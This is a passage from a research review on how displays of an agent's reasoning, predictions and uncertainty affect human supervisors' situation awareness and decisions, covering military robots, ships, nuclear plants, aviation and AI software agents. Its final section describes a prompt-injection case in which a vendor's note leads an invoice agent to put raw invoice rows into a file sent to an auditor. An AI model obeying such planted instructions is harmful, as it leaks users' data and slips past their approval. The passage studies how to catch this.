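Stowers and colleagues used a similar vehicle task and added predictions and uncertainty one at a time, as the squad robot's designers did. They published early results in 2016 and the final paper, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, in 2020. All three displays showed the agent's reasoning, such as that a vehicle called Hawk was the fastest aircraft available. The second display added predictions, such as that Hawk should arrive first. The third also showed a piece of information the agent lacked and the assumption it made instead. In one mission, the agent lacked information about how long a search would take and assumed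 that the missing man would be found quickly.

Bhaskara reports that, in the early results, correct acceptance was lowest with reasoning alone, higher with predictions and highest with uncertainty. However, people rated the display with predictions most usable and the one with uncertainty least usable. The early report did not include significance tests, so either ranking could be due to chance. If both are real, a designer who chose the display that users rated highest would get lower correct acceptance than with the one they rated lowest.

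Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, list the 2020 Stowers paper among the experiments in which transparency made decisions more accurate without slowing them or raising workload. They also cite it, along with Mercado and colleagues, for the finding that information about uncertain conditions can increase correct acceptance. Mercado's increase was small and not significant, so that finding presumably rests on the Stowers paper. Tatasciore and her co-authors say the Stowers paper also found higher usability ratings. Those ratings are hard to reconcile with the early ranking, unless the improvement came from predictions or the low rating for uncertainty did not hold up.

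Although this evidence doesn't establish how much predictions contributed to people's decisions, it suggests why stating an assumption could be useful. Suppose the supply robot's display adds "assumes the gravel is dry" to its forecast. A soldier who knows that it rained all night can then refuse the detour. If the display showed only "ten minutes late", nothing in it would link the rain to the plan.

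### Predictions and fuel use

In 2015 Julia Wright and three colleagues tested predictions in a task where people chose routes themselves. Participants directed a simulated team of soldiers between checkpoints, picking one of three routes each time, and tried to use as few resources as possible. The basic display colored the routes red, yellow or green by the energy or time they would take. A fuller display also showed reasons in text boxes and a bar graph, and the fullest added a graph of how each choice would affect resources for the whole mission.

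According to Bhaskara, the displays did not affect the soldiers' own use of resources in either of the study's two experiments. In the second experiment, the team also had a robot, which used battery power and fuel. People with the basic display used the most fuel, and those with predictions used significantly more than those with reasons alone. Battery use did not differ in this way. Both fuller displays made people spend longer at each checkpoint than the basic one did.

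Bhaskara suggests that the predictions may have hindered performance. But the harm appeared in only one resource, so it could be due to chance. People who could see the totals may also have deliberately used fuel to save something else. In addition, the predictions concerned the results of participants' own choices, and there was no recommendation to accept or reject. The study suggests that forecasts can slow people down without improving results, but it is weak evidence that forecasts mislead supervisors.

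### The convoy and the time stamp

Stronger evidence of harm comes from two experiments with RoboLeader, an agent that helps one person manage several robots. In the first, reported in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), 60 people supervised a convoy of one crewed and two unmanned vehicles. RoboLeader suggested a detour 18 times over three missions, and 12 of the suggestions were right. Participants also watched camera feeds for threats and read a commander's messages, from which they sometimes learned that a danger on the original route had passed. They could make every decision correctly from the map and these messages, without RoboLeader's advice.

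One group of 20 saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog. The third group saw the reason and how many hours ago the report had come in. The percentages below are calculated from the average number of mistakes in each group.

| RoboLeader's message | Correct acceptance | Correct rejection | Level 1 SA | Level 2 SA | Level 3 SA | Trust (12 to 84) |
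|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 93% | 46% | 1.35 | 11.40 | 1.90 | 58.6 |
| Recommendation and reason | 91% | 81% | 0.10 | 13.15 | 3.85 | 54.4 |
| Recommendation, reason and age of report | 94% | 56% | 3.85 | 11.20 | 6.15 | 61.6 |

People correctly rejected RoboLeader's plans much more often when they were given the reason, but adding the age of the report undid most of the improvement. Both changes were significant. People trusted RoboLeader least when they had the reason alone, which is also when they were best at catching its mistakes.

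Wright and colleagues included the age of the report to make people think about the quality of the information. They concluded that it instead created ambiguity, which people dealt with by deferring to RoboLeader. A supervisor who reads that a report of fog is four hours old still has to work out whether fog usually lasts that long. The sentence about the missing man in Stowers's experiment left less to work out because it stated which assumption might fail.

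The instructions may also explain this result. The experimenters told participants that each detour was at least as safe as the original route, so anyone unsure what to make of an old report had good reason to take the detour. Some of what the researchers counted as complacency may therefore have been caution. Their other experiment makes caution less likely to be the full explanation. Participants there could see the dangers on both routes, and the age of the report was still associated with worse performance and quicker decisions. The agent's reason alone now had little effect on how often people accepted bad advice. *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016), a dissertation on the same experiments, reports that people who knew about both routes rejected more recommendations whichever message they saw. An agent's reasoning may matter most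 to supervisors who lack other information.

The convoy study is also one of the few to measure both situation awareness (SA) and decisions. Bhaskara counts the squad robot experiment as the only one of five studies that measured SA, but in the convoy study Wright and colleagues asked participants questions about all three SA levels during each mission, phrased as requests from the commander. Level 1 scores were significantly higher when participants saw the age of the report as well as the reason than when they saw the reason alone. Level 2 scores did not differ significantly. Level 3 scores rose from each message to the next, and this trend was significant, although the overall difference between the groups fell just short of significance.

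The group with the best scores for perception and projection therefore made many more bad decisions than the group given the reason alone. None of the questions were about RoboLeader, so a supervisor who was well aware of the surroundings could still be poorly aware of the agent. Level 1 questions were about people and objects around the convoy, Level 2 questions were about the reasons for the participant's own choices, and Level 3 questions were about the convoy's future. Wright and colleagues suspect that participants kept a good watch on the street by leaving the route to RoboLeader.

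### Choosing a vehicle with an imperfect adviser

Since 2021, researchers at the University of Western Australia and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group have studied these decisions using many variations of one task. Participants choose one of two unmanned vehicles for a mission based on how quickly it arrives, how hard it is for others to discover and how little fuel it uses. The weight of each criterion changes from mission to mission. An automated adviser called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B.

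An invented mission shows how the advice can go wrong. Lower numbers are better.

| | Weight | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to destination | 45% | 20 | 30 |
| Discoverability | 45% | 6 | 4 |
| Fuel | 10% | 3 | 5 |

Before weather is considered, Vehicle 1 is better on time and fuel, which together carry 55 percent of the weight. The map shows a thunderstorm on its path that adds 14 minutes, raising its time to 34 minutes. Vehicle 2 is then better on criteria that carry 90 percent of the weight. If the Recommender does not account for the storm, it will wrongly recommend Vehicle 1.

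With low transparency, participants see how the Recommender weighs the three qualities. With high transparency, they also see a bar for each vehicle's score, a symbol for every condition the Recommender took into account, and the amount added or subtracted for each condition. In the example, the bar for Vehicle 1 would show 20 minutes and no storm symbol. A participant can find the mistake by comparing the bar with the map. Because the high-transparency display adds both the Recommender's reasoning and its predictions, these experiments cannot show which of them helps. In these experiments, unlike Mercado's, a faulty recommendation comes with a faulty explanation, which the participant has to catch.

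The first study in the series, by Bhaskara and colleagues in 2021, found that more transparency made people accept more bad advice and made them worse at telling good advice from bad, according to the 2024 paper by Tatasciore and colleagues. In later experiments, transparency made people better at telling the two apart, but mainly because they accepted more of the good advice. Transparency also did not reduce the effects of time pressure or a second task.

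Gegoff and colleagues tested whether showing people how the Recommender reached its scores could make up for differences in its reliability. They divided 193 people into four groups and gave each group a Recommender that was reliable on either 65 or 90 percent of 120 missions. All the groups saw the final scores, and two also saw how the Recommender had reached them. Participants had to choose a plan and judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate. Choosing Plan A counted as a correct acceptance only if both the choice and the judgment were right.

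By this strict measure, the fuller display raised correct acceptance from 88 to 94 percent. It helped most with the less reliable Recommender. People who saw only the final scores did worse with it than with the reliable one, while those who saw the calculations did about equally well with both. They also made correct decisions faster, in 13.5 seconds instead of 18.0.

Correct rejection did not improve. People with the fuller display correctly rejected 76 percent of bad plans when the Recommender often erred and 65 percent when it seldom did. This fits the worry that people check a reliable agent less. If the drop is real, uncertainty information is less useful to supervisors of a good agent than the earlier calculation implies. But the evidence for it is weak, because the test of whether the effect of reliability differed between displays was not significant, and each person with the reliable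 Recommender saw at most 12 bad plans.

This experiment comes closest of the Australian ones to measuring awareness of the agent. Judging whether the agent's information is accurate takes some comprehension (Level 2 SA), and the fuller display helped most with the unreliable Recommender, where someone who always answered "accurate" would have been wrong most often. However, participants could sometimes find the answer by matching symbols on the map with symbols on the bars, which takes little more than careful perception. They also did not have to predict anything that the display did not already show.

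### Stating confidence instead

The 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues compared transparency with a simpler kind of uncertainty information. For 67 of the 131 participants, the Recommender labeled each piece of advice "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The experimenters explained that these labels meant a 90 or 60 percent chance that the advice was correct, and the labels were accurate. The other 64 participants saw no labels. Everyone completed 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high transparency, and the Recommender was right on 75 percent of them.

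High transparency again raised the rate of correct acceptance, from 85 to 91 percent without the labels and from 87 to 91 percent with them. The rate of correct rejection barely changed, from 72 to 73 percent in both groups. The labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust.

People did use them. The table compares the two kinds of advice, with overall accuracy calculated from the averages as before.

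| Label | Correct acceptance | Correct rejection | Overall accuracy | Accepting every plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% | 82% | 60% |
| Highly confident | 91% | 64% | 88% | 90% |

When the Recommender was highly confident, people accepted more of its advice, good and bad. Their bias toward accepting grew (c went from −0.23 to −0.53), but their ability to tell good advice from bad did not change significantly. The label gave only an overall level of confidence, without identifying what might be wrong with the advice. Tatasciore and colleagues distinguish it for this reason from Mercado's statement about fog, which concerned one condition that went into the plan. The two experiments together suggest that uncertainty information helps people catch bad plans when it identifies something they can check. This remains a hypothesis because the tasks differed in other ways,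 and nobody has yet compared the two kinds of statement in one experiment.

The researchers had hoped that "somewhat confident" would prompt people to check the detailed display for the mistake. It apparently did not, since the correct rejection rate on those missions was 74 percent with low transparency and 75 percent with high transparency.

Confidence labels can help when they mark advice that is probably wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots used an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Its advice was correct 89 percent of the time when its confidence was high and 25 percent of the time when it was low. If there are only two options, a pilot who always rejects the low-confidence advice will be right 75 percent of the time in those cases, without having to assess the icing. Some pilots reported doing this. The Recommender's "somewhat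 confident" advice was still more likely to be right than wrong, so people never had reason to reject it on the label alone.

### Letting people choose what to see

People might pay more attention to details they request than to details they are shown without asking. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in two experiments with a Recommender that was right on 80 percent of missions. Each participant completed 50 missions with low transparency, 50 with high transparency, and 50 in which they could choose the level.

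The 73 people in the first experiment asked for the fuller display on 39 percent of missions, although doing so took no extra time. Twelve never asked for it. People chose it for missions they had rated as harder (5.5 on a ten-point scale, against 3.9 for the others), but they did not choose it significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Being able to choose did not make them more accurate than either fixed display did, and it raised their workload ratings compared with missions where they had no choice.

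In this experiment, the fixed high display did not improve discrimination over the low one either, so there was little benefit for choice to increase. The researchers suspected that this was due to the six-second preview of each mission and the mixing of low and high transparency from one mission to the next. They removed both for the second experiment, which had 88 participants. Participants asked for the fuller display on 43 percent of missions, but again, having the choice did not improve their accuracy.

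Opening the display only when a mission looks difficult may be the wrong way to catch the Recommender's mistakes. A mission looks difficult when the weights are nearly equal or several conditions affect the vehicles, but the Recommender can overlook a storm in a mission that looks easy, so the proposals that most need checking might be the ones that look routine. The participant has to decide whether to open the display before seeing the evidence that would justify opening it. A soldier with the supply robot would have the same problem if they had to tap to see the explanation for a detour.

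The 2025 paper also pooled the group's six experiments that compared low or medium transparency with high. On average, high transparency led to more correct acceptance, better discrimination, faster decisions, lower workload, and higher trust and usability. However, it did not improve correct rejection, and it made people more inclined to agree with the agent. This is a serious shortcoming for a supervisor whose main purpose is to stop bad plans.

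Awareness measures could help explain the gap. People who accept a bad plan may never have looked at the bar with the missing storm symbol, or may have looked without realizing what the absence meant. Both failures lead to the same choice but need different remedies. A failure of perception requires a display that draws attention to the missing symbol, and a failure of comprehension requires one that explains why its absence matters. The researchers propose eye tracking, which would show whether people looked at the bar, but an experimenter would have to stop the mission and ask questions to find out whether they understood it.

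## Transparency and situation awareness in other fields: control rooms, aircraft, ships and cars

Few experiments in any field have tested whether a more transparent display makes people more aware of what an agent is doing. Of the 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed in 2022, nine measured situation awareness (SA), and three of those were about the Autonomous Squad Member. The other six involved a simulated nuclear control room, a helicopter mission, drones (two studies), a simple ground robot and a self-driving car.

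Five of the nine studies found some gain in SA. These included three of the four studies in which people could take over from the agent and one of the four in which they only monitored it, the squad robot experiment with predicted outcomes. The only study in which people judged an agent's proposals found a gain on one measure of SA but not on another.

This tally is weak evidence. Whether a difference counts as a gain depends partly on the number of participants, which ranged from 10 to 176 across the review. One team produced both drone studies. Twelve of the 17 studies used people without expertise in the task, typically students or local residents. Some studies reported so few statistics that van de Merwe and colleagues could not pool the results.

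### Why adding information in layers hides the effect of predictions

In all 17 studies, each more transparent display kept the information from the previous one and added more. The squad robot experiment can therefore show what predictions add for someone who already has the robot's status and reasons, but not what predictions would do without the reasons. These invented scores illustrate why this limit matters.

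| Display | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 50% | 50% |
| Status and reasons | 60% | 60% |
| Status, reasons and predictions | 70% | 70% |
| Status and predictions | 50% | 70% |

A cumulative experiment tests only the first three displays, so it would give the same results in both cases. In case A, predictions help only people who also know the reasons, so the designer has to show both. In case B, predictions are enough on their own, so the designer could leave out the reasons.

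Each display in a cumulative series also shows more than the last, so a drop in scores might come from general clutter rather than from the latest addition.

A factorial design avoids these problems by testing every combination. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, used one to study people who approved or aborted the landing of a probe on Mars. One group got no background information, a second saw screens about satellite positions, dust storms and the entry angle, and a third saw the same screens and answered questions about them. In each group, some participants only looked at six charts of the proposed landing, while others also had to mark each chart as good, bad or maybe. The researchers tested all six combinations on 90 people with a computer adviser that was always right, and on another 90 with one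 that was right 60 percent of the time.

People who got the background information first made better judgments and were better at recognizing when the adviser would be wrong. Everyone saw the charts, which forecast the probe's heating, acceleration and other quantities, so the experiment did not test whether forecasts help. The results suggest that people judge a forecast better when they know the conditions behind it. However, Srivastava and colleagues measured "shared situation awareness" by whether a participant's judgment matched the adviser's, which reflects decisions more than knowledge.

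### Nuclear control rooms

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The first two concerned automation of individual components, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. In the third, an agent took over the procedures for starting up the whole plant. These details come from van de Merwe and colleagues.

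| Experiment | What the crew learned about the automation | SA measure | Effect on SA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: components | What equipment had failed | SART (self-ratings) | None |
| 2: components | What equipment had failed, and why | SART (self-ratings) | Higher |
| 3: whole plant | The agent's current step, alerts, past activity and list of actions to take | Process Overview Measure | None |

In the second experiment, crews rated their own SA higher when spoken feedback included the cause of a failure than when it gave only the failure or when there was no spoken feedback. Because these were self-ratings, the crews may have become more confident without knowing more. The addition that raised the ratings was a reason rather than a prediction. In the squad robot experiment, by contrast, adding the robot's motive did not significantly improve comprehension.

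The crews' performance is stronger evidence that visible automation helped. In both component experiments, crews responded faster to upsets, detected more problems and achieved more of their goals, although SA ratings did not improve in the first. Crews also found the work less demanding in both experiments.

None of these findings held for the agent that ran the plant. Crews with the additional displays detected fewer deviations in the plant and made fewer checks than crews without them. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators lacked the capacity to follow the plant and the agent at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. Operators without those displays had to work out what was happening from the plant's own readings, which may have kept their attention on the important ones.

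The contrast between component automation and the plant-wide agent does not prove that separate displays were the problem, because the type of automation and the SA measure also changed, and the component experiments included some dedicated displays too. Skraaning and Jamieson concluded, more cautiously, that developers should not assume transparency helps with agents just because it helps with components. The supply robot is more like the plant-wide agent, since it chooses its own actions and a soldier must track both the robot and the surroundings.

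### Helicopters and drones

A study of an artificial co-pilot had a more favorable result. In *Transparency for a Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent in a Manned–Unmanned Teaming Application*, Roth, Schulte and colleagues (2020) tested an agent that helps a helicopter crew manage its systems and plan missions that also involve drones. The agent gives more or less help depending on the crew's workload. An earlier paper on the same project, *Design And Experimental Validation Of Transparent Behavior For A Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent*, points out that such changes can make it hard for the crew to form a stable mental model of the agent.

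The more transparent display added symbols for projected outcomes, uncertainty and the events that justified the agent's intervention. With it, people evaluated the agent's plans faster, and their scores rose on SAGAT but not on SART. Both measures came from the same experiment, so a difference in participants or tasks cannot explain the disagreement. Most likely, SART reflects confidence more than knowledge, so the SAGAT result deserves more weight. Because the display added all three kinds of information at once, the gain in SA might come from any of them.

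In the two drone studies by T. Chen and colleagues (2014 and 2015), participants monitored several drones, steered them away from hazards by hand and searched for targets. SA improved when the display showed a drone's previous, present or projected flight path, and also when it showed a message from the drone about what it could do, such as "I can follow my flight path". Workload ratings fell, and people began evasive maneuvers sooner and found more targets. A projected path is a prediction that a supervisor can use at once, because it shows whether a drone is heading for a hazard. However, these studies have a similar limitation, because the results as van de Merwe and colleagues describe them do not separate the effect of the projected path from the effects of the past and present ones.

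The two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX are an example of what can happen when the crew knows too little about the automation. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) treats them as a case of failed transparency design. A system called MCAS could push the nose down automatically, and emails between its developers and the regulator show that the developers deliberately made it unobtrusive to pilots. The case supports telling pilots that a system exists and when it is acting, but it does not help a designer decide whether to add predicted outcomes to a display that already shows this information.

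### A ground robot and a self-driving car

Guznov, Lyons and colleagues (2020) came much closer to testing predictions separately. Their participants watched a simple robot follow a track and put it back whenever it strayed. In one version, the robot sent messages about what it perceived and did, such as "I see an obstacle on the right, so I am turning left". In the other, it added the expected result, such as "in order to avoid a collision". The addition did not improve SA or performance, but it raised workload ratings, mainly for physical demand, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading.

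This result suggests that not every predicted outcome improves SA. Anyone who reads that a robot is turning away from an obstacle already knows that it is trying not to hit it, whereas a soldier could not easily work out from the supply robot's turn alone that it would arrive late. Among the nine SA studies, only this experiment and the squad robot experiment clearly added predicted outcomes as a separate step. Their conflicting results make sense if a forecast helps only when it contains something the supervisor doesn't already know.

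There is even less evidence from driving. The review includes two studies in which people watched a self-driving car and never had to intervene. One used a display, based on Lyons's scheme for robots, that showed when the autonomous mode was available, what the car perceived and why it made each maneuver. Van de Merwe and colleagues report only one SA result from the two studies, which is that SA did not differ between displays. This may reflect the task more than anything specific to cars, since a passenger with nothing to decide has little reason to study the display.

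### Ships that avoid collisions

A later experiment did find that people became more aware of an agent they were not controlling. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, asked 34 navigators to interpret information from a system that steers a ship to avoid collisions and groundings. The experiment used 16 traffic situations of varying complexity and four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

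According to van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the researchers first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what a supervisor needs to know under the international rules for preventing collisions, and then developed the displays in workshops with five. Van de Merwe (2023) explains in *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* that the information follows four stages of the system's work: detecting objects, assessing the risk they pose, planning an action and carrying it out. The researchers used these stages, which engineers had used to decide which parts of a job to automate, to decide which parts of the automation to show.

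More transparency improved SA without raising workload. Complex traffic generally impaired SA, raised workload and slowed navigators down, regardless of the display. But with more transparency, navigators understood the system's reasoning (Level 2 SA) well even in complex traffic. This may be because a turn in heavy traffic has many possible reasons. When a ship swings right with six vessels nearby, a navigator has to work out which of them it is avoiding, unless the display marks that vessel.

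Some of the gain may come from navigators reading the answers off the display. That still helps a supervisor who needs the answer quickly, but navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display included its reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore warn developers to be careful in time-critical uses. A navigator who has thirty seconds to decide, rather than twenty minutes to read the reasoning, may do better with the planned course alone.

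The experiment is stronger evidence for showing reasons than for showing predicted outcomes. A planned action shows the navigator the ship's intended course, but not the outcome of the encounter, such as how closely the two ships will pass.

A second ship study tested support for projection more directly. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) gave nautical students and licensed navigators labels, diagrams and simulations of what the system was doing, and measured their SA with SAGAT. Participants preferred the layers that supported Level 3 SA. But the layers did not improve SA uniformly across the three levels, and the researchers noticed that participants tended to make decisions passively. People may like a forecast because it spares them the effort of making their own, which would explain both the preference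 and the passivity. A designer who relied on users' preferences would not discover the passivity.

### Army aviators and an additional panel

The US Army has also studied automation that adapts to an aviator's workload. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 aviators did four simulated cockpit tasks at once: responding to warning lights, answering radio calls, tracking a target and managing fuel. When a model estimated that the workload was too high, the automation either offered to take over a task or took it over without asking. In half the sessions, a panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds that triggered the automation. Each aviator worked with both kinds of takeover, with and without the panel. The experimenters froze the simulation to ask SAGAT questions, on which average scores could range from 0 to 1.

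| SA level | No panel, automation takes over | No panel, aviator decides | Panel, automation takes over | Panel, aviator decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Level 2, comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Level 3, projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Vogl and colleagues write that aviators had better comprehension and projection without the panel, and recommend leaving it out by default. Their averages support this for comprehension, but average projection was higher with the panel (0.63) than without it (0.29). Both differences were significant. Their discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted mix of scores that best separates the two displays, also points to lower projection without the panel, because projection has a negative weight and sessions without the panel score higher on the mix.

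The evidence that the panel increased workload is similarly weak. Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of the performance scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload. With the original sign restored, the scores show that with the panel, the aviators multitasked more efficiently (0.80 against 0.63) and did slightly better on the warning lights. Their workload ratings on a questionnaire did not differ significantly. These data therefore don't adequately support the recommendation to hide the panel.

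The data also do not show that the panel helped aviators foresee what the automation would do. The report's example of a projection question is how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating. Those requests came every 30 seconds, so the question tested a sense of time more than an understanding of the automation.

Comprehension depended more clearly on who made the decision. Scores averaged 0.84 when aviators decided whether to hand over a task and 0.64 when the automation took it. One comprehension question asked which tasks had recently been automated, and people are likely to remember handing over a task themselves. The result fits the earlier view that people lose awareness when they process information passively. It also suggests that asking a soldier to approve the supply robot's detour could improve comprehension more than adding another symbol to the display,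 although perception was somewhat lower when the aviators had to decide.

### What happens when researchers pool the studies

Jessie Chen, who led the work on the SAT model, summarized its results optimistically in the slides *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Chen, 2021). The slides report that operators perform better as transparency increases, with no significant rise in workload. They also warn that projections may lead people to trust an unreliable agent too much.

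Other researchers were less convinced. Skraaning and colleagues judged in 2020 that it was too early to accept the SAT model as validated. They found that designers put the same kind of information at different levels, or repeated it at several, even within the laboratory that created the model. They also called the squad robot's effects on SA small. (They print the effect sizes as 0.6 to 0.7, about ten times the Army's figures.)

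In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, part of the research for a 2023 thesis, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies of task performance and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. The true average effect could still be positive but too uncertain to establish from ten studies, or transparency could help in some tasks and hinder in others. In the nuclear experiments, for example, an average of the results for component automation and the plant-wide agent would describe neither. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) addressed the same problem in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, in order to improve models that predict human performance.

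A better average for performance would not settle the question about SA, because the nuclear crews in one experiment performed better without rating their awareness any higher. Knowing what separates the successes from the failures matters more to a designer.

### What seems to decide the outcome

Task type is the most obvious candidate. People who may have to take over or decide have a reason to learn what the agent is doing, and van de Merwe suggests that transparency has little effect when the supervisor has no means of control. The review's tally and the aviators' better comprehension when they made the decision are both consistent with this. The ship experiment is a partial exception, because the navigators did not steer. But the experimenters had told them to interpret the system's behavior, so understanding it was their main task rather than something to do while watching for threats.

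Integrating new information into the main display is a plausible recommendation but less well tested. A soldier who sees the predicted delay beside the robot's route does not have to look elsewhere for it. The plant-wide agent had separate displays and brought no benefit, but the aviators' separate panel was associated with higher projection scores. Settling this would require an experiment that compares the same information in the main display and in a separate one, with the agent and task unchanged.

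The helicopter study shows that the choice of measure can decide the result even when what people know does not change. SART does not always miss gains, since the only SA gain in the nuclear experiments was on SART. SART and SAGAT may measure different things, so a gain on one should not be treated as the same finding as a gain on the other.

Expertise probably matters too, but the direction of its effect is hard to predict. Licensed navigators already know the rules that the ship's system follows, so they can make sense of its reasons quickly. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) provides some indirect support. Its participants followed a collision-avoidance aid much more often than those in an earlier study, after the researchers had built the usual rule of turning right and passing behind the other ship into the aid's algorithm and explained this in the instructions. However, this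 comparison measured compliance rather than awareness, and the aid's advice had changed along with the explanation.

Experts, however, may need less help from a display, because they can often work out a machine's reasons and foresee the results from the basic readings. Most of the reviewed studies used novices, so the gains they report may overstate what trained supervisors would get from the same displays.

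## Supervising AI software agents

The agents in the earlier experiments had only a few options, such as taking a detour or recommending a vehicle. An agent built on a language model, which is AI that produces text and code from written instructions, can edit files, run programs, use websites and send messages, often over dozens of steps. Its supervisor is usually the person who gave it the task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that this person has to pursue a goal, judge the agent's steps and foresee their consequences at the same time, while the agent produces material faster than anyone can review it.

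*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how human approval of an agent's actions can fail. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user has no reason to refuse unless they know how the agent made the file.

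### Awareness of the task, the agent and the team

In *Supporting Human-AI Teams*, Endsley (2023) divides the situation awareness (SA) that people need when they work with AI into awareness of the task, the agent and the team. In the invoice example, these would include knowing which invoices disagree (task), that the agent built the report from raw rows (agent) and whether anyone has checked the attachment (team). An accountant could know the invoices thoroughly and still approve the email. Similarly, people in the convoy experiment who watched the street well were poor at catching their adviser's mistakes.

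Endsley's talk *Supporting Human-AI Teaming* also separates transparency from explanation. Displays of the present and the future support SA best, while explanations mostly concern the past and help people build mental models. A message that report.csv contains raw rows lets the user stop the email. An explanation the next day that the agent obeyed a vendor's note comes too late to stop it, but the user learns from it to expect trouble when the agent reads outside documents. Endsley notes that systems that learn make it harder to form good mental models, so that lesson may not last.

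Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four ways of overseeing coding agents: setting limits in advance, planning together with the agent, monitoring it in real time, and reviewing the result. Several of the 2026 experiments tested review, the only one of the four that comes too late to prevent a harmful action.

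Other researchers have applied Endsley's three levels to the agent itself. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) proposes comparing the range of outcomes that a person and an agent each anticipate, to measure how closely their expectations agree. *AURA-Eval* (2026) scores the awareness of risk in an agent's written reasoning separately from the agent's decision, since an agent may recognize a danger and still act unsafely. Neither measure replaces a test of the supervisor, who may see only a file name while the agent mentions the raw rows in its reasoning.

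### A preview, a plan and a forecast

Three kinds of display about an agent's future are easy to confuse.

| Display | Invoice example | What the supervisor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | "Send report.csv to the auditor" | The agent's next action |
| Plan | "Compare the invoices, add up the totals, write a report, send it" | The steps the agent intends to take |
| Forecast | "The auditor will receive every row of every invoice" | What an action will cause |

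Only the forecast is a predicted outcome as the robot experiments used the term. The Autonomous Squad Member's most basic display already showed its plan, and projection (Level 3 SA) improved when the researchers added the expected cost of the robot's action. A software agent that lists its next ten steps therefore provides the kind of information the Army's participants had before the expected cost was added.

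*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) sorts an agent's messages by content, level of detail and channel. The level of detail runs from an immediate action through a short sequence of steps to a long-term goal, and the channel can be sight, sound or touch. The content has three levels modeled on Endsley's, and the third includes both planned actions and predicted outcomes. An experiment that adds "Level 3 transparency" under this scheme might add only a plan, and its results would then not be comparable with the Army's.

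Li and colleagues recommend showing less detail when the user knows the task well, because an experienced user can infer the agent's intentions from fewer cues. They applied the scheme to three scenarios but did not test it in an experiment, and they caution that transparency does not guarantee SA. Their advice about familiar tasks looks risky for the invoice agent, because a user who has watched it succeed a hundred times would see the least detail when a vendor's note misleads it.

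Users want previews, at least for actions they can't undo. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, for five everyday tasks. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student first. All 20 students mentioned that it hadn't asked before sending, and 18 wanted a preview. On a five-point scale of how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, the students averaged 4.65 for the email and no more than 2.85 for any other task. One student had told the agent to send the email and still expected it to wait for a review.

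The students also rated how well they understood, before the agent acted, what it would do. This is close to projection, but it is a self-rating rather than a test. The average was 3.20 for the email and 4.00 for finding a file, and the ratings did not differ significantly across the five tasks. A preview would have let the students correct the email's wording, but it would not have helped with the invoice email, because it would have shown the correct recipient and an ordinary file name.

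### The same facts, organized around a consequence

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases and compared it with three others. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and assigned 20 to each screen. Each volunteer approved or denied 12 requests from an agent, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension score | Median decision time |
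|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| User's instructions and a log in time order added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The last two screens contained the same facts. In the log, the reviewer had to find the step where the agent selected raw rows and connect it with the attachment. The consequence screen showed that connection in a statement above the buttons, which began "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and included the fact that the auditor would receive the file. The screen also highlighted the log entries behind the statement. It did not label the email a violation, so the reviewer still had to judge whether it broke the rules.

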